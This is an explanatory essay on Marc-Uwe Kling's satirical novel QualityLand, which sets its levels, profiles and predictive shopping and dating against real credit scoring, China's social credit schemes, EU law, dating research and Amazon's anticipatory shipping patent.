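# Ratings, levels and predictive algorithms in Marc-Uwe Kling's QualityLand

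## The novel, its author and its plot

*QualityLand* (2017) is a satirical novel by the German author, songwriter and cabaret artist Marc-Uwe Kling. It is set in the near future in an unspecified western country where software picks people's friends, partners, news and purchases, and every citizen has a level, a score from 1 to 100. The story follows Peter Jobless, who scraps machines for a living, as he tries to send back a parcel.

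Kling, born in Stuttgart in 1982, was already famous in Germany for *The Kangaroo Chronicles* when the novel came out. These stories about a comedian who ends up sharing his Berlin flat with a communist kangaroo began as a weekly radio podcast and became a best-selling trilogy, as DW reported in *HBO to adapt German satire 'QualityLand' into series* (2019). *QualityLand* has much in common with German cabaret, a form of political stand-up that often includes songs: running gags, puns on company names, and dialogue that works when read aloud.

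Ullstein published the German original on 22 September 2017, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's entry for *QualityLand* (2017). It came in a light and a dark edition with identical chapters. Grand Central Publishing released Jamie Searle Romanelli's English translation on 7 January 2020, the date Kirkus Reviews (2019) gave in its advance notice. In 2020 Kling also published a sequel, *QualityLand 2.0*, and a graphic novel with the illustrator Zachary Tallent. Kling's *Questions & Answers* page lists nine languages besides German, including Arabic, Japanese and Lithuanian. *Marc-Uwe Kling*, the author note from his American publisher, Hachette Book Group, puts sales at more than half a million copies.

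That note also describes an HBO series as in production, which is out of date. HBO ordered one in 2019, with Mike Judge, co-creator of *Silicon Valley*, and Josh Lieb as writers. It dropped the series while Judge went to work on a revival of *Beavis and Butt-Head*, as TheWrap confirmed in *Mike Judge Comedies ‘A5,’ ‘Qualityland’ Scrapped at HBO*. The project had not reached casting, according to The A.V. Club's *HBO scraps Mike Judge comedies A5 and Qualityland*. According to a later author note at Schweitzer Online, both novels are again being adapted for the screen, but the note gives no studio or date, so it is weak evidence for a new adaptation.

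Kling called the book a "funny dystopia" in a video dated 21 September 2017, which shows him at a press conference where the reporters are household appliances and robots. In *Die dystopische Heiterkeit von Marc-Uwe Klings multimedialem QualityLand*, the literary scholar Alexandra Rassidakis (2024) asks how the comedy and the dystopia fit together. In her reading, the book has the structure of a classic dystopia, except that nobody forces the citizens of QualityLand to do anything, which she finds disturbing. The rulers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* keep people content with a drug and genetic manipulation, whereas people in QualityLand willingly give up privacy and independence because the services that take them away are convenient. Earlier critics had called the novel a warning despite its exaggeration. Rassidakis thinks the comedy makes the warning more effective, because readers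 who laugh feel at a safe distance and then recognise their own phones in the story.

### The setting

Kling opens the story with a travel guide for first-time visitors to QualityLand. Two years before the country was founded, an economic crisis struck that was so severe people called it the crisis of the century, although it was the third of those in a decade. The government panicked and turned to the management consultants Big Business Consulting (BBC), who decided that the country needed a new name above all. The old one was worn out, and polls showed that it appealed only to backward-looking nationalists, who had little money to spend. A new name would also get rid of some awkward historical obligations, which the guide attributes to the country's army having gone a little too far in the past. The guide leaves out the old name, but Rassidakis identifies the references to Germany and the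 Second World War.

The consultants hired an advertising agency, which supplied a new name, image, culture and heroes. The name "QualityLand" was chosen because it looks good after "Made in". A new calendar, QualityTime, starts from the country's founding. The cities were renamed Growth, Progress and Profit, with QualityCity as the capital.

The new national identity comes with a rule that anyone speaking about QualityLand may use only superlatives. Parliament therefore approved the change of name by the "greatest" majority, and a visitor who calls QualityLand a special country is corrected, because it is the most special one. (The joke is a little stronger in German, where *besonderste* is a superlative that ordinary usage does not allow.) Language rules are an old device of the genre, best known from Newspeak, the reduced official English of George Orwell's *1984*. Rassidakis finds Kling's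 version too blatant to be menacing, and it is mostly silly as a threat. Still, a real censor might like the rule, because without positive or comparative forms nobody can say that things in QualityLand are fairly good, or were better last year.

The agency also changed the country's surnames, because it thought that names like Müller, Schneider and Wagner sounded medieval and would put off high-tech investors. It decreed that every boy takes as his surname the job his father held when he was conceived, and every girl her mother's. The agency seems to have missed that Müller, Schneider and Wagner are also jobs (miller, tailor and cartwright), though these names had long been passed down regardless of what the parents did. Under the new system, people can tell someone's background from their surname. The travel guide promotes a pair of famous twins, Scarlett and Robert, whose German surnames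 translate literally as "prisoner" and "guard", which suggests that their parents met in prison. A backbencher named Martyn has a surname that strings together four of his father's grand positions. He normally uses only the last, but wears the full name on a badge when he shows school groups round parliament. Peter Jobless got his name because his father was out of work when Peter was conceived.

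The government abolished history lessons fifteen years before the story and replaced them with lessons about the future, whose core message is that technology will solve every problem. A schoolgirl on one of Martyn's tours remarks that when the political parties renamed themselves to suit the new identity, they also dropped some inconvenient adjectives, such as "social", "green" and "democratic". The law forbids repairs of any kind. Kling calls the statutes *Konsumschutzgesetze* ("consumption protection laws"), a play on the German term for consumer protection.

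### The plot

The ban on repairs gives Peter his trade. He took over his grandfather's second-hand shop, with its scrap press, two years before the story begins, and has earned little more than the rent since. He is supposed to scrap faulty machines, but he spares some and hides them under his shop. The damaged machines in the story include a drone with a fear of flying, a combat robot with post-traumatic stress disorder and an electronic poet with writer's block. According to Kirkus Reviews, Peter's girlfriend, Sandra Admin, has just left him on the advice of QualityPartner, the dating service that matched them. Then TheShop, the dominant online retailer, sends him a pink dolphin-shaped vibrator that he neither ordered nor wants. TheShop normally sends people products they have not ordered, but its algorithm is supposed to choose only things they want. Peter decides to return the vibrator.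 To succeed, he would have to show that the supposedly perfect algorithm made a mistake, and much of the country is organised around the belief that such algorithms do not make mistakes.

On the way Peter meets Kiki, a mysterious woman who sees through the system and tries to get round it. She leads him to an old man who explains how it works. Rassidakis points out that this is a stock arrangement of the genre, also found in *1984* and Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*. A possible lover brings the frustrated hero to a knowledgeable older person, whose explanation is as much for the reader as for the hero. Under the old man's influence, Peter begins to refuse what the system requires and takes his case to the public. He changes little, soon goes back to using the system's offers, and rises in society. Critics disagree about this outcome.

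In a parallel story, an android called John of Us runs for president against a right-wing celebrity chef. The argument for his candidacy is that a machine with superhuman abilities would use them for the common good. He wins but dies in an attack before he can carry out his programme. The end of the sequel suggests that he survives as a bodiless intelligence in the network. Rassidakis recognises Donald Trump in the chef, who has a tower with his own name on it.

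In the sequel, Peter works as a therapist for machines and tries to sort out the relationship problems of household appliances, while Kiki looks into her own past and gets into trouble with a remote-controlled killer, according to the summary in the catalogue of TIB, a German research library. Readers differ on how hopeful the story is. The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *Qualityland* (2019) liked the first novel a great deal but thought its mildly optimistic ending was the least plausible thing in it. Rassidakis looks for hope in the odd household that Peter and Kiki form with the broken machines, but adds that this happy community literally consists of the system's waste products.

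### Profiles and recommender systems

The companies in the novel sell different things, but they all depend on the same two real technologies, profiles and recommender systems. A *profile* is the stored data from which a system infers a person's tastes and worth. A *recommender system* is software that predicts what a person will choose and uses the prediction to select what to show or offer them.

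A music streaming app, for example, keeps a profile of each listener that records which songs she plays to the end, which ones she skips after ten seconds, and perhaps at what time of day. The recommender then looks for other listeners with similar profiles. If most of them play a song she has never heard, it estimates that she will probably play it too. It does this for many songs, ranks them, and offers her the ones at the top. The app then adds whether she listens or skips to her profile, which it uses for the next round of estimates.

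This procedure doesn't require any information about why she did something. If she leaves a playlist running because her hands are wet, the record looks the same as if she loved it. She can also react only to what the app has offered. If an early guess is wrong, the app offers more songs of the same sort, she plays some of them because they are there, and those plays enter her profile as evidence that the guess was right.

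Kling has a similar scene in the first chapter. A self-driving car takes Peter home and plays soft-rock hits to please him, as he has heard such music for all twenty-three years of his life. He asks the car to turn it off. The car is relieved, admits that it prefers industrial music when it drives alone, and plays him some. Peter finds that this music, which no one had ever played for him before, suits his bad mood rather well.

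Companies in the novel use the same predictive method for everything. WIN, a former search engine whose name stands for "What I Need", uses it to supply answers before anyone has asked. TheShop uses it to choose goods for people, and QualityPartner uses it to match them with partners. Kling's companies differ from real ones mostly in how confidently they act on their predictions. A streaming app that guesses wrong loses ten seconds of someone's attention, while TheShop ships a parcel before it knows whether its guess was right.

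### Kling on digital companies

Kling is not very specific about what real technology he had in mind. On the *QualityLand* page of his website, he explains that the book is largely about "personalization and its absurdities", a phrase that names no particular company. Rassidakis, following an earlier study by Jakob Kelsch, writes that most of the gadgets in the novel are conceivable extensions of existing features and apps. The author Thomas Ramge made a similar point in a podcast that used the two novels to introduce artificial intelligence, published on the site of the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Ramge said that nobody would want the world as Kling describes it, but that Kling is excellent at showing where technology is heading. These readers' judgements do not establish what Kling drew on when he wrote the book.

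Kling has been much plainer about the companies themselves. On 30 June 2026 the Berlin newspaper taz published an interview by Julien Gupta (2026), *Marc-Uwe Kling über Digitalkonzerne*, on the Digital Independence Day, which Kling had called for. On the first Sunday of every month, people are meant to join in switching one service from a powerful digital company to a provider that takes data protection and democracy more seriously. Kling listed search engines, browsers, payment systems, email, streaming and messengers as services to switch. He told Gupta that anyone who thinks through how dependent they are on such companies every day will find it creepy, but that fortunately there are alternatives everywhere. He said that hope lies in doing something, and that this is at least an attempt.

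An organisation named Save Social coordinates the campaign, whose partners include libraries and adult education centres. The campaign's website, Digital Independence Day's *Jeden ersten Sonntag auf die gute Seite wechseln*, gives instructions as recipes, each with a preparation time and a level of difficulty. Leaving Amazon as a shopper takes ten minutes and counts as very easy; moving a photo collection away from Google or Apple takes ninety and counts as medium. The political argument on the site is that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have an influence over public life that no one should have, that users give it to them, and that users can therefore take it back. Taking it back is easier with some services than with others. A shopper can leave Amazon without anyone else, but a new messenger is of little use until one's friends have moved as well, which is presumably one reason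 for having a common date.

Readers of *QualityLand* will see the likeness to Peter's quarrel with TheShop, though Peter refuses alone and the campaign asks people to refuse together. Kling has not said that the campaign grew out of the novel. At *39C3* (2025), the congress that the hacker association Chaos Computer Club held in Hamburg that December, he and Linus Neumann gave a session titled "Die Känguru-Rebellion: Digital Independence Day", where Kling read new material about the kangaroo.

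## How levels score and sort citizens

People in QualityLand have levels because a dating service once wanted to speed up its searches. Kling explains this in the travel guide's chapter "Level". At the start of the chapter, a man turns a traffic light green by snapping his fingers, which his level allows him to do, and a visitor beside him wonders whether he really did it.

### From dating filter to national score

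QualityPartner had so many profiles to search that its programmers gave each one a number. For a heterosexual woman at level 16, the system then searched only heterosexual men at level 16. A million men and a million women make a trillion possible couples, but sorting both into a hundred equal levels and matching only within each level leaves ten billion. While the number stayed inside the software, nobody could boast about it, and a bad one did little harm beyond narrowing someone's choice of dates.

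Then the marketing department heard about the levels and made them visible, and users competed for higher ones. Banks, employers and public bodies began to pay for the data. RateMe, the division that calculates and sells levels, now earns more than the rest of QualityPartner. Its name comes from an employee who misheard the Nirvana song "Rape Me" as a request for a rating. The company had already used the song in its advertising when listeners pointed out the mistake.

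Joining RateMe is voluntary. A new member gives it access to her data by kissing a tablet and immediately gets a level. The level combines scores in 42 categories, which members can look up. They include discipline, IQ, humour, age, body mass index, sex appeal and genes. Others are job, income, wealth, address, friends, relationships, table manners, how quickly someone answers messages on social networks, and openness to new products. Kling notes in brackets that humour is a controversial category and taste a very controversial one. Family medical history also counts. The reason given is that nobody wants a partner who will probably get cancer, but it also affects the level that a bank buys.

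Rumour has it that there are 58 more categories, which would bring the total to 100. QualityPartner treats these, and the weight of each category, as a trade secret. A citizen who takes up running can therefore see her athleticism score rise without knowing how much it counts compared with, say, a better address.

According to another rumour, nobody is at level 1. People at level 2 are meant to think someone is still below them, because people who believe they have nothing left to lose are dangerous. There is probably nobody at level 100 either, so that people at level 99 keep improving themselves and still have someone to look up to.

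### What a level changes

Kling calls the privileges that come with a high level *Levelfähigkeiten*, literally "level abilities", a term that would suit a computer game. Restaurants serve high-level guests before people who arrived earlier. There are even stories of people who can wave a departed underground train back into the station. In the sequel, Rassidakis writes, some high-ranking citizens have the privilege of erasing the media record of their misdeeds.

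The level matters more when money is involved. Banks lend according to it, and employers put it in their job advertisements, 81.92 per cent of which urgently seek an IT technician at level 16 or higher. RateMe data is also hard to hide. When Peter takes Sandra to a musical, the android at the door greets him by name, although he always stops his name from being displayed to people nearby. Peter guesses that it recognised his face, since all robots made by myRobot now have access to the RateMe database.

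People with a single-digit level, whom Kling calls the Useless, receive the harshest treatment. They lose privileges until they can hardly take part in society, and the police may stop and search them without suspicion, as Müller (2021) points out in *Der Freiraum des Unbestimmten*, an article on three German novels about digital societies. Districts where many of them live carry a warning, and the official advice is to avoid these areas, according to Maiste (2025) in *Der Einfluss technologischer Errungenschaften auf den gesellschaftlichen Stellenwert eines Individuums*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu.

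### The upward and downward spirals

A hundred points separate each level from the next, so citizens can always work on a small improvement. Someone who gets fitter raises her overall level, and a better job, a higher income and a bigger bank balance then follow almost automatically. The travel guide cheerfully adds that the spiral can carry people down at least as fast. The spiral works in both directions because job, income and wealth depend on the level and are also among the 42 categories that determine it.

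Kling gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose level 11 begins at 1,100 points, level 10 at 1,000 and level 9 at 900, and a man has 1,130 points.

| Invented event | Points lost | Points left | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | – | 1,130 | 11 |
| His girlfriend leaves him | 70 | 1,060 | 10 |
| Friends at level 11 drop him to protect their own levels | 30 | 1,030 | 10 |
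| His employer, who prefers staff at level 11 or above, cuts his hours | 50 | 980 | 9 |

He lost 70 points through the separation and another 80 through its consequences, and he is now one of the Useless. If he had started with 1,190 points, he would have had 1,120 after the separation and stayed at level 11, so neither his friends nor his employer would have had a reason to react. Two people with almost the same record can fare very differently because one of them was close to a level boundary.

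How far a person's level falls depends on how much further loss each lost point causes. If each lost point leads to the loss of another half point in the next round, a first loss of 70 is followed by losses of 35, 17.5 and so on, and the total approaches 140. If each lost point leads to the loss of another whole point, the losses never shrink, and the level falls to the bottom of the scale. Because the weights are secret, nobody in QualityLand can tell which case applies to them.

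Peter falls in much the same way. Maiste recounts that Sandra leaves him because of her promotion and that he drops to the Useless, which puts him at level 9 or lower. Machines stop using the polite form of address with him. His friends turn away because they fear, with good reason, that knowing him could lower their own levels. One writes that he means no harm and that Peter will surely understand somehow, which Peter does. Peter also loses his health insurance, and health is one of the 42 categories.

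The old man who later explains the system to Peter describes a second way people can lose standing, even without losing points, in a speech Müller quotes at length. If the system classifies someone as a loser, it shows him adverts for junk food, offers him wretched flats and hides the better jobs from him. If he finds such a job anyway and applies, software rejects him long before a human reads the application. A person who sees only the options of a Useless person will find it hard to become anything else, so the old man calls a profile a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is harder to fight than a low score, because people can see their level but not which jobs the system has hidden from them.

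### What critics make of the levels

Müller interprets the levels using the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of "governmentality", the ways in which those who govern steer people's behaviour. On this view, a modern state needs to give few orders, because it collects statistics about its population and arranges people's options so that they choose what it wants. Over time, people learn to discipline themselves. Drawing on an author named Herder, Müller argues that large companies now hold much of the data this requires and have begun to govern. People in QualityLand exercise to earn points, although no law obliges them to.

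This explains the self-improvement well, but the police searches less well. The officers who stop one of the Useless still work for the state, and they justify the stop with a private company's number. Public bodies in the novel are customers of RateMe, so the state keeps its power to coerce people but pays a company to judge whom to coerce. Müller herself reads the searches as a comment on racial profiling, which is much older than any scoring company.

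Maiste is more interested in what the classification does to Peter. She notes that Kling often describes him as half-conscious or without emotion when he deals with machines, and concludes that he doubts the system long before he acts on his doubts. When Sandra is ashamed of his surname, he agrees with her. When a woman named Melissa Sex Worker later hears it and says that she understands, he instead asks what she has understood. Maiste sees the beginning of his resistance in that question. She also thinks that his resistance achieves nothing, since TheShop sends the vibrator back to him and his social position stays the same. Her claim about his position is hard to reconcile with Rassidakis, who writes that Peter rises in society, but even a rise would not be a victory over the levels, because it would only move him higher in the system he objected to.

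An unsigned review of Kling's novel on the website Salon Futura compares the levels with "wuffie", a social ranking system in a novel by Cory Doctorow. The reviewer thinks that the younger Doctorow praised such a system and that Kling knows how it would turn out. Doctorow's novel is *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), which uses the spelling "Whuffie". It is less favourable to the system than the review suggests, since its hero loses nearly all his Whuffie. Whuffie also depends on what other people think of someone, whereas a company assigns levels by a secret method, and a citizen of QualityLand who is popular with everyone she knows could still be marked down for her genes.

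### Schufa

Müller gives the German credit agency Schufa and China's social credit system as real examples of social scoring. Schufa is a private company that estimates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the result to banks, shops and phone companies. *Social Scoring*, a late 2023 podcast episode from the civic education agency bpb, makes the same comparison and begins with a reading from Kling's travel guide. The guest, the media scholar Michael Seemann, recalled looking for a flat in Berlin. Nobody can demand a Schufa report from a tenant, but without one he was not even invited to viewings. He said people are free to refuse if they are willing to live on the street. The kiss with which people join RateMe is voluntary in much the same way.

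The two companies also have similar origins. In the 1920s Berlin's electricity company sold fridges and other appliances on instalments to customers who had paid their electricity bills on time. Its employees realised that other traders would like to know who these customers were, and in 1927 they founded Schufa, according to *Wie funktioniert Scoring* by Schule des Hörens und Sehens. RateMe likewise started with information that a company had gathered for its own use and then found buyers for, though nothing shows that Kling had Schufa's history in mind.

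Schufa and RateMe base their scores on very different data. Schufa holds data on more than 90 per cent of adult consumers, including their bank accounts, mobile phone contracts, repaid loans and unpaid bills, according to teaching material from the Zentrum für Schulqualität und Lehrerbildung, a German institution for school quality and teacher training. It does not store their income, occupation or marital status, and their address does not affect the score. RateMe uses all four. The two systems were more alike in their secrecy when the novel came out, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that Schufa need not disclose its formula. In 2025 Schufa announced a simpler score with twelve published criteria.

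Seemann listed many other scores, including insurance tariffs that depend on a fitness tracker or a sensor in the car, and the penalty points that German drivers collect for traffic offences. He did not find having so many scores especially dystopian, since people have always judged one another. A bad bowler can leave the bowling club and look for respect elsewhere. He was alarmed that QualityLand combines all these judgements into one number that nobody can escape. This seems to be the most important difference between the novel and present-day Germany. It would disappear if Germany's separate scores were combined in the same way, and a landlord who asks for a credit report already uses a number from one part of life in another.

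### China's social credit system

The comparison with China is weaker than it first seems. Müller writes that the state there awards points for people's behaviour under blanket surveillance, but she also calls the system only partly realised, and research on China better supports the second statement. Noesselt (2022), in *Chinas Sozialkreditsysteme*, found many state and commercial schemes under one name and no uniform system. The government's 2014 plan provided for blacklists and for "red lists" of people with good records, but local authorities decided which behaviour counted as bad.

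Some of the schemes do resemble RateMe. In a pilot in Rongcheng, participants started with 1,000 points, gained more through voluntary work and lost some when they broke rules. A high score brought advantages at libraries and swimming pools, while a very low one could affect promotions, access to schools and universities, and the purchase of train and plane tickets. Sesame Credit, a commercial score for users of the payment service Alipay, depended partly on what people bought and how long they spent online. Observers had expected the central government to adopt one of the private models nationwide, but it did not. Noesselt also mentions reports that a low score could lower the scores of friends and relatives, which is what Peter's friends fear.

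The central government has kept building the system since then, mainly by connecting records. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures covering public authorities, companies, social organisations and individuals, and new national rules on how to clear a bad record took effect in April 2026. Neither introduced a single score for every citizen. A Chinese debtor who ignores a court judgment may be barred from buying high-speed train tickets. This penalty is severe, but it results from one entry on one list and does not depend on his everyday behaviour.

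### What EU law would allow

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain forms of social scoring by companies and public authorities. The ban concerns AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. RateMe would probably meet both conditions, because it turns dating data into grounds for refusing a loan, and a slow reply to a message can contribute to a police search. The ban applies even when people have agreed to the scoring, so consent given by a kiss would not exempt RateMe.

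The ban does not cover assessments that serve a specific purpose and comply with other laws. For example, a credit agency may still use people's payment history to predict whether they will repay a loan. The Act classes AI systems for credit scoring, recruitment and health insurance pricing as high-risk, so companies may use them but must meet requirements such as human oversight. The privileges are a harder case because the ban is about bad treatment. A restaurant could argue that it only treats some guests well, though the guests who wait longer as a result might consider that bad treatment.

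Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores would also cause trouble for RateMe. Both concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In the first, C-634/21, a bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency Schufa. The bank could not explain the score. Schufa would not explain the weighting, and it argued that it only supplied a number while the bank made the decision. The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. RateMe could therefore not leave all the responsibility to the banks and employers that buy its levels.

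The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under this ruling, QualityPartner could probably keep its exact formula secret, but it would have to tell Peter why he had become one of the Useless and could not simply refuse to discuss the 58 secret categories.

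Near the end of the novel, Peter asks the newly elected John of Us to let everyone see and correct their profiles and to make the algorithms that decide about people transparent. The GDPR, which took effect eight months after the book came out, gives people the right to see their data and correct mistakes in it. The Austrian case provides some of the transparency Peter asks for.

The programmers' original subroutine might well be allowed under all of these rules. A dating service that sorts its members by a number, and uses the number only to suggest dates, keeps their data in its original context. It would need explicit consent to use people's genes and medical histories, but a kiss on a tablet might be enough.

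## How TheShop and QualityPartner choose for people

OneKiss is TheShop's premium service and the favourite project of the company's founder, Henryk Engineer. People also join it with a kiss on a tablet. This kiss replaces every order they would otherwise have placed, whereas joining RateMe only requires them to give access to their data.

### OneKiss and the unconscious wish

Kling explains how TheShop works in the first chapter, when Peter comes home. Once a customer has joined, the system calculates what he wants, consciously or unconsciously, and when he wants it, and TheShop sends it to him. A delivery drone reaches Peter's shop just as he does, which stopped surprising him long ago. The drone suggests that he open the parcel at once, offers to post a video of the unpacking, and mentions that it records everything anyway. Afterwards it asks him for a rating.

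The parcel contains the latest QualityPad, the tablet Peter uses to pay and to reach his data. He already has the previous quarter's model and was not aware of wanting another, so he supposes that the wish must have been unconscious. He remembers the video, forces a smile and gives a thumbs up. Then he gives the drone ten stars, because any lower rating would bring a survey asking why he was not completely satisfied. TheShop now has a film of a smiling customer and a perfect score, although Peter felt no enthusiasm for the tablet.

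Peter's guess about the unconscious wish means that no parcel could show the system to be wrong. A parcel that pleases him counts as a correct prediction, and one that puzzles him counts as meeting a wish he did not know he had. The philosopher Karl Popper called such claims unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict them. Even a parcel that pleases Peter is therefore poor evidence that the system predicts his wishes correctly, because a puzzling one would have fit the claim just as well.

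This hardly matters with a tablet, and Peter crumples up the old one and throws it away. It matters more when the pink dolphin vibrator arrives. *Das ist der Algorithmus, wo man mitmuss!* (2021), a teaching guide to the novel from the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg, describes his attempts to return it. The hotline does not help, so he goes to a service centre, where people with low levels wait longer. The staff refer him to the terms and conditions, which let customers return only products they do not want. Peter says he does not want the vibrator, but the staff reply that the algorithm has calculated that he does. Since TheShop sends OneKiss customers only what the system has calculated they want, they can never return anything.

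The idea of an unconscious wish has some merit. People often enjoy a book or a dish they would never have asked for, and a shop with enough data might find such things for them. To know whether it had succeeded, the shop would have to decide in advance what counts as a wrong guess, such as a parcel that stays unopened for a month. Returns cost real retailers a lot of money, but they also show which guesses were wrong. TheShop loses its best evidence of wrong guesses because it refuses returns.

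Kiki doubts that the company minds its mistakes. In the English edition of Kling's novel, she tells Peter that "corrections cost money" and that algorithms are there to raise profits. She gives the example of a man who misses out on a job because another man with the same name once urinated in his boss's swimming pool. Nobody will tell the applicant why he was rejected, so he can't complain to anyone about the mistake.

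### Peter's problem

Kiki tells Peter that he may have been sent the vibrator because his profile is wrong or because someone has stolen his identity. She sends him to an old man, who develops the first idea. He says that the common saying that everyone lives in their own world is literally true online, because search results, news and adverts differ from person to person. He points out that this world adapts to people's profiles, although most people believe it adapts to them. After looking at TheShop's profile database, Peter concludes that he lives in the wrong world because his profiles are wrong. The old man likes this so much that he names it "Peter's problem".

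Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg treats the vibrator as a symptom of Peter's false profile. It compares the profile with his surname, another label that he did not choose and that affects how people treat him.

If a profile is also a self-fulfilling prophecy, as the old man says, Peter may gradually become the man it describes. An example with invented numbers shows how a wrong guess can persist.

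Suppose a shop sends a man 100 books, each a cookbook or a travel guide. He would keep 50 per cent of the cookbooks and 80 per cent of the travel guides, but the shop knows only that customers with similar profiles kept 50 per cent of the cookbooks and 40 per cent of the travel guides. It gives these figures as much weight as the results of sending him ten books of each kind.

| Invented policy | Cookbooks sent (kept) | Travel guides sent (kept) | New estimate for cookbooks | New estimate for travel guides |
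|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send only the current best guess | 100 (50) | 0 (0) | 50% | 40% |
| Send ten travel guides as a test | 90 (45) | 10 (8) | 50% | 60% |

Under the first policy, the shop never finds out that he prefers travel guides. Its estimate for cookbooks is exactly right, so a manager who checks the predictions against the sales will see no error. The ten test books are enough to correct the ranking, because the shop now counts 12 successes in 20 instead of 4 in 10. Engineers call such testing exploration, and many real recommender systems reserve some suggestions for it.

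The man in the first row now owns fifty cookbooks. If he starts to cook from them and comes to love it, he will keep more of the next hundred, and a profile that was wrong at first will have become accurate. This is less certain than the rest of the argument, because Peter has heard soft rock all his life and still likes industrial music the first time a car plays it to him. Music chosen for the wrong profile kept him from discovering that taste but didn't remove it.

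The novel's one clear test of Peter's profile is his vote in the election. John of Us, who can normally calculate how people will vote, admits afterwards that he had not expected Peter's vote. TheShop can claim that Peter unconsciously wanted a parcel he rejects, but nobody can explain away his vote in the same way.

### A better partner is now available

QualityPartner is more successful at persuading Peter that it knows best. Before Sandra, he had a girlfriend named Mildred. They had met offline, which both found rather embarrassing. They argued a lot, and life with her was exciting. One day they logged in to QualityPartner and compared their profiles for fun. The system told them that they did not fit together and offered each a better partner. Kling writes that they thought about this for a very long time, but by his own figures only twelve days passed between the comparison and the day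 Peter and Sandra each changed their status to "in a relationship".

Peter and Sandra never argue. On their anniversary, he takes her to a historical musical because his assistant has told him that she loves them. Peter hates musicals, especially historical ones, but for some reason his profile does not mention this. When QualityPartner declared Sandra his best possible partner, it was therefore missing a fact that Mildred might well have known. Seeing the musical will presumably make his profile even less accurate.

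Sandra then gets a promotion and rises two levels. QualityPartner matches people within their level, so new men become available to her, although nothing about Peter has changed. She receives a message that a better partner at a higher level is waiting and that she only has to choose OK. Peter smiles at her. She smiles back, then focuses her pupils on the OK. Marc-Uwe Kling writes on his website that nobody in QualityLand has to make difficult decisions any more, because the answer to every question is OK.

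Sandra could have ignored the message. Rassidakis summarises Kelsch (2019), in *Transparente Individuen im intransparenten System*, as arguing that people in QualityLand are free to decide in principle but cannot use this freedom, because personalisation algorithms make all their decisions. Sandra's case is a little different because she makes the decision herself, but the company chooses the moment and presents leaving Peter as an upgrade. In her review, *Surprise in the Post*, Cook notes that the novel also has an app for couples called Kinder (German for "children"), which predicts what their offspring would look like.

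Psychologists have tested whether profiles can predict attraction, and the results count against QualityPartner. For *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel had single people fill in questionnaires with more than a hundred measures of their traits and preferences, then go on four-minute speed dates. They used machine learning to predict from the questionnaires who would desire whom. The models explained 4 to 18 per cent of the differences in how much people desired others in general, and 7 to 27 per cent of the differences in how much others desired them. They could not predict whether one person would like another more than these general tendencies suggested. So a dating service might be able to calculate something like a level, which estimates how desirable someone is to people in general, without being able to predict which two people belong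 together.

Speed dates measure first impressions, and QualityPartner has far more data than a questionnaire provides. But Peter and Mildred were already a couple, and QualityPartner might have learned more by asking them whether they were happy than by comparing their profiles. In 2020 Joel and colleagues combined 43 studies of more than 11,000 couples. People's own judgements of their relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted their satisfaction much better than their personal traits did. Once the researchers had these judgements, adding the traits did not improve the predictions.

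Real dating services also rank their users, but less openly. Tinder once used a hidden desirability score, which it called Elo after a rating system for chess players. In 2019 it said that it no longer relied on the score and gave priority to people who were active at the same time, though likes still influenced whom the app showed. In 2018 Hinge introduced a daily suggestion that uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which pairs members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have. In late 2025 Tinder was testing a feature called Chemistry, which asks users questions and, with permission, analyses the photos on their phones. None of these systems gives people a public score that also affects how banks treat them. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", while QualityPartner keeps looking for replacements after it has found someone a partner.

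### Amazon's patent

TheShop sends goods before anyone orders them, a practice with a real precedent in *anticipatory shipping*. *Method and system for anticipatory package shipping* (Lakshman, McKenna and colleagues, 2011), a patent that belongs to Amazon, describes such a method. The idea was already several years old by then, since an application published under the same title by the European Patent Office (2013) lists an American filing of 17 December 2004.

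In this method, Amazon packs one or more items before anyone has bought them and sends the parcel to a chosen geographical area without a complete delivery address. If someone in the area orders the item, Amazon completes the address while the parcel is on its way. A later application, whose claims RPX reproduces, describes a computer system that checks where parcels in transit are, analyses "business variables" related to their contents, and determines what should happen to each one.

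Amazon would choose the items from sales trends, earlier orders, searches, wish lists, shopping carts and how long a customer's cursor rests on a product, according to Reuters Events' *Amazon Looks To Ship Stuff Before You Order It*. The parcels could wait at a hub or on a lorry until an order came in. If none did, Amazon might offer the item to someone at a discount or as a gift, since a return could cost more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Amazon ship items before you've even purchased them?*. A gift could also help "to build goodwill", according to the patent, as quoted in RetailWire's *Amazon gets mind reading/shipping patent*.

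Anticipatory shipping can work without predicting what any one customer will order. Rossman Partners' *Amazon Anticipatory Shipping* (2014) calls prediction for a specific customer risky and unpromising, and argues that the method becomes useful where many customers live close together. As an invented example, if 1,000 people near a hub each have an independent 2 per cent chance of ordering a new game tomorrow, Amazon can expect about twenty orders and could send ten copies to the hub with little risk. If it sent a copy to one of these people and treated it as sold, as OneKiss does, it would be wrong 98 times out of 100.

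If a prediction is wrong under Amazon's patent, the company has a parcel to get rid of, and a customer who does nothing owes nothing. With OneKiss, the prediction replaces the order, and the customer has to deal with the mistake. It is unclear whether Amazon ever used the method as described. When the patent made the news, Retail Dive noted that the company did not say whether it had tested the method.

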